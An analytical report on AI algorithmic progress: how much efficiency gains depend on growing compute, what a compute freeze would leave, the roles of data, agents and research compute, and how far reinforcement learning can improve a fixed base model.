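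Those errors could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI criticizes the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930 in an abstract for a 2026 conference. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow their disadvantage. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress under every variation the researchers tried, but the total is very uncertain.

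Other studies agree that the Transformer mattered but disagree on how much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the paper that separates compute-dependent from compute-independent innovations, suggested that the benefit of switching to Transformers might grow with scale, and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated only a 6.6-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, with an upper limit of about 28-fold, because their statistical model attributed most progress to the passage of time. Depending on the model, the same saving can therefore be counted as one large invention or as a decade of small ones.

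Compute-independent innovations are the ones that would help a developer with no new chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found gains of about 1.7-fold from components such as the newer representation of word order, for which Gundlach and colleagues found a 1.44-fold gain. To keep efficiency growing 3-fold a year, a developer would need about two independent 1.7-fold gains every year, or more if they overlap as much as those in the MIT FutureTech experiments did.

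### Progress at fixed compute

Forethought, drawing on an earlier version of the MIT FutureTech study, compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in the size of training runs. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as developers used larger training runs every year. The same inventions would have raised it only 155-fold if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

Holding compute at 10^18 FLOP roughly halves the pace of efficiency gains with either of two starting dates. Over 96 months, a 21,400-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, or one every 6.7 months, while the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP is 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months. Epoch AI converts a total similar to the larger gain into 2.23-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 months, which implies a period of about 12 years. Over that period, a 155-fold gain would be one doubling every 20 months.

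This changes the simple accounting of a freeze. In the earlier example, compute grew 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and freezing compute left 44% of the old rate of progress. If half of the growth in efficiency, on the logarithmic scale, depended on larger training runs, the freeze would also reduce efficiency growth from 3-fold to about 1.73-fold a year:

ln 1.73 / ln 12 ≈ 0.22

Progress would continue at 22% of the old rate, so one year's worth would take about four and a half years. The rate may be even lower, because the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, which a laboratory can make only once.

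The choice of reference model can change the measured rate of efficiency improvement. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use the same methods and grow larger every year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency improves by 63% a year. Compared with a plain Transformer, their efficiency does not improve after the first model. For a company estimating how long it can go without new chips, the useful comparison is with its own latest methods rather than with LSTMs.

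Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sees a different problem in Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger network lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, even though utilisation is only back where it started and the growth in compute already includes the new chips. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its basic tuning, add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year.

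### Better data

The MIT FutureTech researchers did not test the effect of training data, which may be the largest omission in their study. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, although changes to the algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. Millidge attributes even the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because earlier training had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks and learn from those successes.

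Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text was chosen with a program that predicts which text will improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text improved efficiency 12-fold on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the newer design improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

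Byrnes reaches a similar split from a single example. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs $73 with a small program called nanochat. Of this 600-fold saving, Byrnes attributes roughly 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to software that uses the hardware more efficiently, and 8-fold to better data. These factors are guesses, chosen partly so that they multiply to 600.

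Better data could let a developer keep improving its models without larger training runs. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods. But results from small models may exaggerate how much data selection helps at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and needs to learn from the best text, while a large one can absorb much more. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows and eventually hurts. The supply of text is also limited, since most public datasets are drawn from the same web crawl.

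Patel and Han also think that their measure undervalues model design. Many of the design changes since 2019 did little for small models, but they stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Laboratories with plenty of chips needed these changes to put their hardware to use, while a laboratory with few chips would have gained almost nothing from them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

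A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It can therefore have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model while doing the same amount of calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a twofold efficiency gain at every scale. They took that figure from published comparisons because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

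The true gain may be larger, and it may grow with compute. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20, with both estimates rising in larger runs. The estimates are too far apart to trust either. If the gain is 7-fold, the MIT FutureTech total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, which would close most of the gap to 22,000. It would also mean an even larger share of past progress depended on scale.

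Mixture-of-experts designs also weaken the idea that improvement ended with the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Developers adopted these designs widely after the Transformer, and according to Forethought's figures, they gave large laboratories another source of rapid efficiency gains. DeepSeek, for example, used one for its V3 model.

### A freeze at today's scale

The comparison at 10^18 FLOP poorly predicts what would happen if a leading laboratory stopped adding compute now. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 million times larger. Forethought notes that the doubling time depends on how much compute is held fixed, and a method that saves little compute at 10^18 FLOP could save a lot at 10^26.

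If the MIT FutureTech extrapolation is right, a laboratory that had been able to train at a constant 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP since before 2017 would have gained the full factor of about 1,300 by switching to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. Scale-dependent methods yield larger gains in larger training runs, even if those runs have stopped growing. A leading laboratory that froze its compute today would get no further gains from the methods it already uses, but it could still benefit fully from new ones.

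The rate of progress would then depend on how often researchers find such methods. Gundlach and colleagues identify only two between 2017 and 2023, and describe progress as long periods of small refinements between rare large changes. Mixture-of-experts designs may be a third. Reinforcement learning is possibly a fourth, although Forethought found no conclusive evidence on how its benefit changes with scale. An average yearly rate is misleading if most of the gain comes from a few inventions years apart.

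The table shows how much progress would remain at different rates of efficiency growth in the same example, where effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year.

| Assumption about efficiency growth after a freeze | Growth per year | Share of the old rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| All measured growth continues | 3-fold | 44% |
| Half of it, on a log scale, depended on larger runs | 1.73-fold | 22% |
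| Data and model design improve as in Patel and Han's small models | 1.57-fold | 18% |
| Only learning algorithms improve, at the rate Byrnes guesses | 1.3-fold | 11% |

The lower rows are better guesses for a typical year between large inventions than for a whole decade. They also leave out reinforcement learning and inference scaling, so total progress could be much faster.

Most of this evidence describes methods from before 2024, and pretraining may have changed since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for the loss of 13 of its models on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The faster decline could reflect better methods, larger training runs, or methods that work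 especially well in larger runs. Outside researchers would need to know how much compute went into each model to distinguish between these explanations.

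## Can better methods be found without more compute?

Researchers have to discover a method before anyone can use it, even if the method works equally well at every scale. A developer that stops adding chips could still try to discover more methods with the same experimental compute by hiring more researchers or running AI agents that do research.

### Why research uses compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so they train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. They repeat the comparison with larger models before adopting the change, because the ranking of methods can reverse as models grow. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how the most useful experiments go to the people planning the big training runs, who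 want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each with one ten-thousandth of the compute of its largest training run. It then tests the best 30 at one hundredth of that run's compute, and the best three at one tenth. The first round uses 0.1 times the compute of the largest run, and each later round uses 0.3 times. If the laboratory tripled the number of ideas in only the first round, the total would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. If three times as many ideas also went on to the later rounds, the total would triple. So the amount of compute that extra researchers need depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

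### How laboratories divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final training runs for their released models with their total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
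|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends partly on a rough estimate for one model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

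Still, a method that halved the cost of final runs and changed nothing else would have saved OpenAI only about 5% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. A developer that needs to save more has to make its experiments cheaper or run fewer. Followers should be able to run fewer because they can learn from the leader which methods work. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

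Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, divides R&D compute by type of work. In the week of 13–20 July, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of that compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish audited breakdowns that also include compute used to serve customers. In their hypothetical example, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

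Compute can move quickly between projects. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. The researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

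### Researchers and experiments in one formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research with two equations. One gives the speed at which efficiency A improves:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

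The other equation combines experimental compute K and labour L, human or AI, into research effort:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli uses. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

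| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

With ten times the labour, a laboratory gets far less than ten times the research effort, only 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3 times at an elasticity of 2. An elasticity slightly below 1 also does little to limit progress for a long time. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that at an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would raise the pace of progress about 30-fold. A developer going a few years without new chips would probably never reach that ceiling.

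Whitfill and Wu also work out when AI researchers would cause a software intelligence explosion. With an elasticity above 1, efficiency grows explosively if φ + λ is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits research effort, and efficiency grows explosively only if φ alone is above 1. They find such a high φ implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

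### Estimates of the elasticity

Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt at one. They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

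For each 1% fall in the relative price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This estimated elasticity of 2.58 implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

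The results differ because the two versions price research differently. The price of a calculation fell sharply over the decade, but training runs grew faster than calculations became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests compute and labor are substitutes if the price of compute is measured per calculation, which fell, and complements if it is measured per near-frontier experiment, which rose.

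Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can hardly show how companies respond when it changes. They acknowledge that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The other estimate, 2.58, drops to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 under a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 implies that the inputs are complements, not substitutes.

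Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude since 2014, which is a separate reason to doubt that raw compute and labour are strict complements. If each researcher could use only a fixed amount, most of the new chips would have been useless for research, and laboratories would hardly have kept buying them for that purpose. This objection is weaker against the near-frontier version of the claim, because laboratories enlarged their biggest training runs along with their research compute.

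More labour could also make each experiment more informative. If a test using one thousandth of the compute of a full-size run accurately predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run 1,000 informative tests with the compute needed for one large run. Whitfill and Wu hold the accuracy of such predictions constant. If AI researchers learned to predict better from small tests, they would ease the shortage of compute, even if labour and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements. Such predictions are harder for methods whose benefits change with scale.

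Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take an elasticity of 1 and give compute about two thirds of the weight. They use annual growth rates of about 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for efficiency, on a log scale where 1.1 is a tripling. The ratio r, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, then comes to

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

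This value of r assumes that compute and labour grow together. If compute is frozen, only growth in labour counts, and because labour has a third of the weight, r falls to about 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise efficiency by about 25%, which is too little for a software intelligence explosion but still useful to a developer that cannot buy chips.

### A model in which only compute matters

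The compute-slowdown forecast by Whitfill and colleagues leaves labour out altogether. It assumes that capability depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experimental compute and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

In this model, freezing compute does not stop progress at once. In the earlier example, compute grew 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. If β is 1 and all compute freezes, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth shrinks. It would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Progress would continue at 30%, then 17%, then 12% of its earlier rate. A short freeze would therefore do much less damage than a long one.

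Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in training compute. The length of tasks the language models could complete rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families. This supports the link between compute and capability when methods stay the same, but it does not test the disputed assumption that experimental compute determines how fast methods improve.

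An appendix adds human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of capability by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grow slowly compared with chips, but AI labour can grow much faster than staff. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the main model predicts that agents will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

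Barnett estimated the total compute that went into developing each of the 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the speed of the hardware used. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that continued, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would need eight times as much compute for a comparable discovery after three years. The catalogue leaves out ideas that neither model used, so it probably understates the compute that research as a whole requires.

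### AI agents as researchers

The data behind these estimates come mostly from a time when humans did nearly all the research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent's day is worth less than a person's on many tasks, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

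OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October agents could complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for inference. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go.

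This labour also requires chips. At the prices customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in August and $2,400 a day by the November report. The heaviest users reached $23,000. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of inference over 250 working days. The same daily amount would rent 50 H100 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but a chip running an agent can't be used for experiments.

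Tadepalli's equation gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. With these exponents, a laboratory that relied entirely on AI labour would do best to use 55% of its research chips to run agents and 45% to run experiments. Anthropic's figure for AI-driven research was 12% in July. If that mainly covers running agents, it suggests that they had not yet displaced many experiments.

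OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August. OpenAI links this to the use of agents but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

The strongest evidence that AI labour speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a wide range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

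METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration so far. Tadepalli replies that this does not rule out growth in research compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's adjustment for added research compute lowers AI's share to 44% and attributes the other 36 percentage points to compute.

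The split depends on Anthropic being able to get more research compute without paying steeply rising prices. A company without capital could not do that, so it would accelerate less, and nearly all of its acceleration would come from labour. If AI made researchers four times as productive, progress would be four times as fast if research compute also quadrupled, but only about 2.1 times as fast if it stayed fixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a similar calculation by Anthropic. Its researchers estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and the company expected this to less than double the rate of progress. Todd doubts the survey and prefers an estimate of 1.6 times as productive, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

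Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited its latest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains. The October report shows at least that a laboratory can automate most of its coding without obviously speeding up discovery.

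Even some forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think research compute affects its timing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027, less than a quarter of its previous share in their example, would delay an explosion by a year. Such a short delay from such a deep cut implies that labour and better methods could make up for much of the missing compute, but the estimate comes from a model with the same uncertain inputs.

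All of these companies were adding chips while they adopted agents, so their records are not enough to separate the two effects. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could separate them. In one, a laboratory would randomly assign compute budgets to its research teams. If teams with the same labour but much less compute found nearly as many useful methods, and those methods still worked in large training runs, a shortage of chips would be a much smaller obstacle to research than the near-frontier estimate suggests.

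## How far reinforcement learning can take an existing base model

A developer that cannot afford to train a new base model can use RL to keep training one it has already paid to pretrain. In 2024 and 2025, RL brought large gains for little extra compute. How long such gains can continue depends on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable, and on how fast the compute needed for each further gain rises.

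### Scoring attempts against each other

Most reasoning models are trained with RL on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, each with its own chain of reasoning.
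2. A program scores every attempt. Many systems give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, uses 1 and −1.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the group-relative advantage:

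advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
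|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two attempts had been correct, the advantages would have been 1 and −1, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in pointless steps on the way to a correct answer. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

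A model therefore has to be fairly good at a task before this method can improve it. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%.

### What the extra training costs

Pretraining gets a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. RL builds on that, and at first it added little to the cost of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that RL raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1%.

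In RL, some chips run the model to produce attempts at problems, and others use the scored attempts to update its parameters. In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, each update uses 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. An attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, including reasoning and solution, so one update can require up to about 11 million tokens of output.

Chips can easily sit idle in such a system because one group has to wait for the other. Khatri and colleagues compared the usual schedule with one in which the generating chips never stop and receive new parameters as soon as they are ready. Both schedules reached about the same final performance, but the continuous one used much less compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips can gain from this kind of engineering without any new idea about how models learn.

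### Equal pretraining loss, unequal capability

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Kaplan replied with figures showing how much capability can change while loss stays the same.

The table gives Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, next to the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with many internal tests added. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

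| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the public score rose by about 18 points in eleven months while loss barely changed. Epoch AI puts the usual pace of the frontier at 16.6 points a year, so later training and longer reasoning advanced the frontier by slightly more than a normal year's progress.

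OpenAI took the opposite route with GPT-4.5, giving it roughly ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another essay by Ord. GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than o1's, yet it scored about five points below o1 on both indexes. In that period, a small amount of RL was a far better use of compute than a large amount of pretraining.

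The pattern continued in 2026 in smaller steps. Between June and August, Anthropic's index rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 to 174.6 for Fable 5.1, while loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. An internal model from August scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 with nearly the same loss, 0.237.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of RL. Two base models with the same loss may still differ, and developers use other methods besides RL after pretraining, such as training on worked solutions. The small gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is also well within the public index's margin of error. More importantly, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before they answer, and Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' gain to that longer reasoning. RL made the longer reasoning useful, but the reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

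### Progress at fixed perplexity

Comparing a handful of famous models may exaggerate the usual rate of improvement, since people remember the most successful ones. Ivanov's November 2026 analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used a broader sample. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

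Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models with known base models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured how well each base model predicted web text, code and other material written after the models' training data ended. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in capability among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula fits the scores well (R² = 0.90), and the result hardly changed when Ivanov used only code or only web text.

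At 6.9 points a year, another gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3 would take about two years and eight months. That gain may have been unusually large because OpenAI was starting from almost no RL. A rate of 6.9 points a year is about 42% of Epoch AI's faster trend for all models.

The study has a small sample, and its results vary more when Ivanov looks at only one developer. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. He thinks the rate may not apply to closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity forced every developer to rely on later training.

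For a developer short of money, 52% is probably too optimistic. It covers everything that improved after pretraining, including training on better examples, some of which may have come from stronger closed models. Ivanov also held the quality of the base model constant but not the budget for training it further, so developers could have increased their RL compute during those 18 months.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

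If RL only helps a model find answers it could already produce, progress on a fixed base model must end once the model finds them reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

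RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it nearly always solves one but never the other.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
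| Average pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 92% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

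Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base models already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions the RL versions produced. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

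Even if Yue and colleagues are right, RL can be very useful. Someone who asks a model for a proof or a diagnosis usually has no program to pick a correct answer out of 128 attempts, so raising the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 90% makes the model useful where it was not before.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that the base model's abilities limit reinforcement learning less strictly than the original result implied. The paper tracked individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some that it previously could not solve within 256 attempts. It also lost the ability to solve others, and as training continued, these losses increasingly hid the gains in the total. Training only on the problems hardest for the model raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones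 could lower it.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it produces a correct attempt. The paper's remedy protects these rare solutions but does not add approaches that the base model lacks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long problem requires many correct steps in a row, so small gains in the reliability of each step compound. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. RL can therefore give the model what is, for practical purposes, a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it could already do.

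*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues. It finds that, in arithmetic, RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it internally represents reasoning errors. This is compatible with large gains on long problems, because a model can become much more reliable without learning a new way to reason.

RL can therefore extend what a model does in practice, but it mainly builds on skills the model learned in pretraining. Most of the experiments behind this conclusion used small models and narrow sets of problems. Yue and colleagues thought that longer training, and tasks in which a model acts over many turns, might bring out abilities that their tests did not find.

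### Training curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues studied the same limit from the side of compute. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the most common AI chips) on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training to test the model on. The share of these that the model got right followed an S-shaped curve:

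R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61. Assuming for illustration that R_0 is 0.30 and B is 1, the curve would look like this:

| RL compute | Success rate | Share of the possible gain |
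|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.33 | 9% |
| C_mid | 0.46 | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.58 | 91% |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.61 | 99% |

The last row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and adds less than three percentage points. In the largest real run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. A developer short of compute can use such forecasts to abandon a poor method early. However, short runs can mislead, because some methods that looked better in them had lower ceilings.

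The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that might take many months of ordinary training to match near the top of the curve. In these experiments, more compute also meant repeating the same problems, so the model may have been running out of new things to learn from them.

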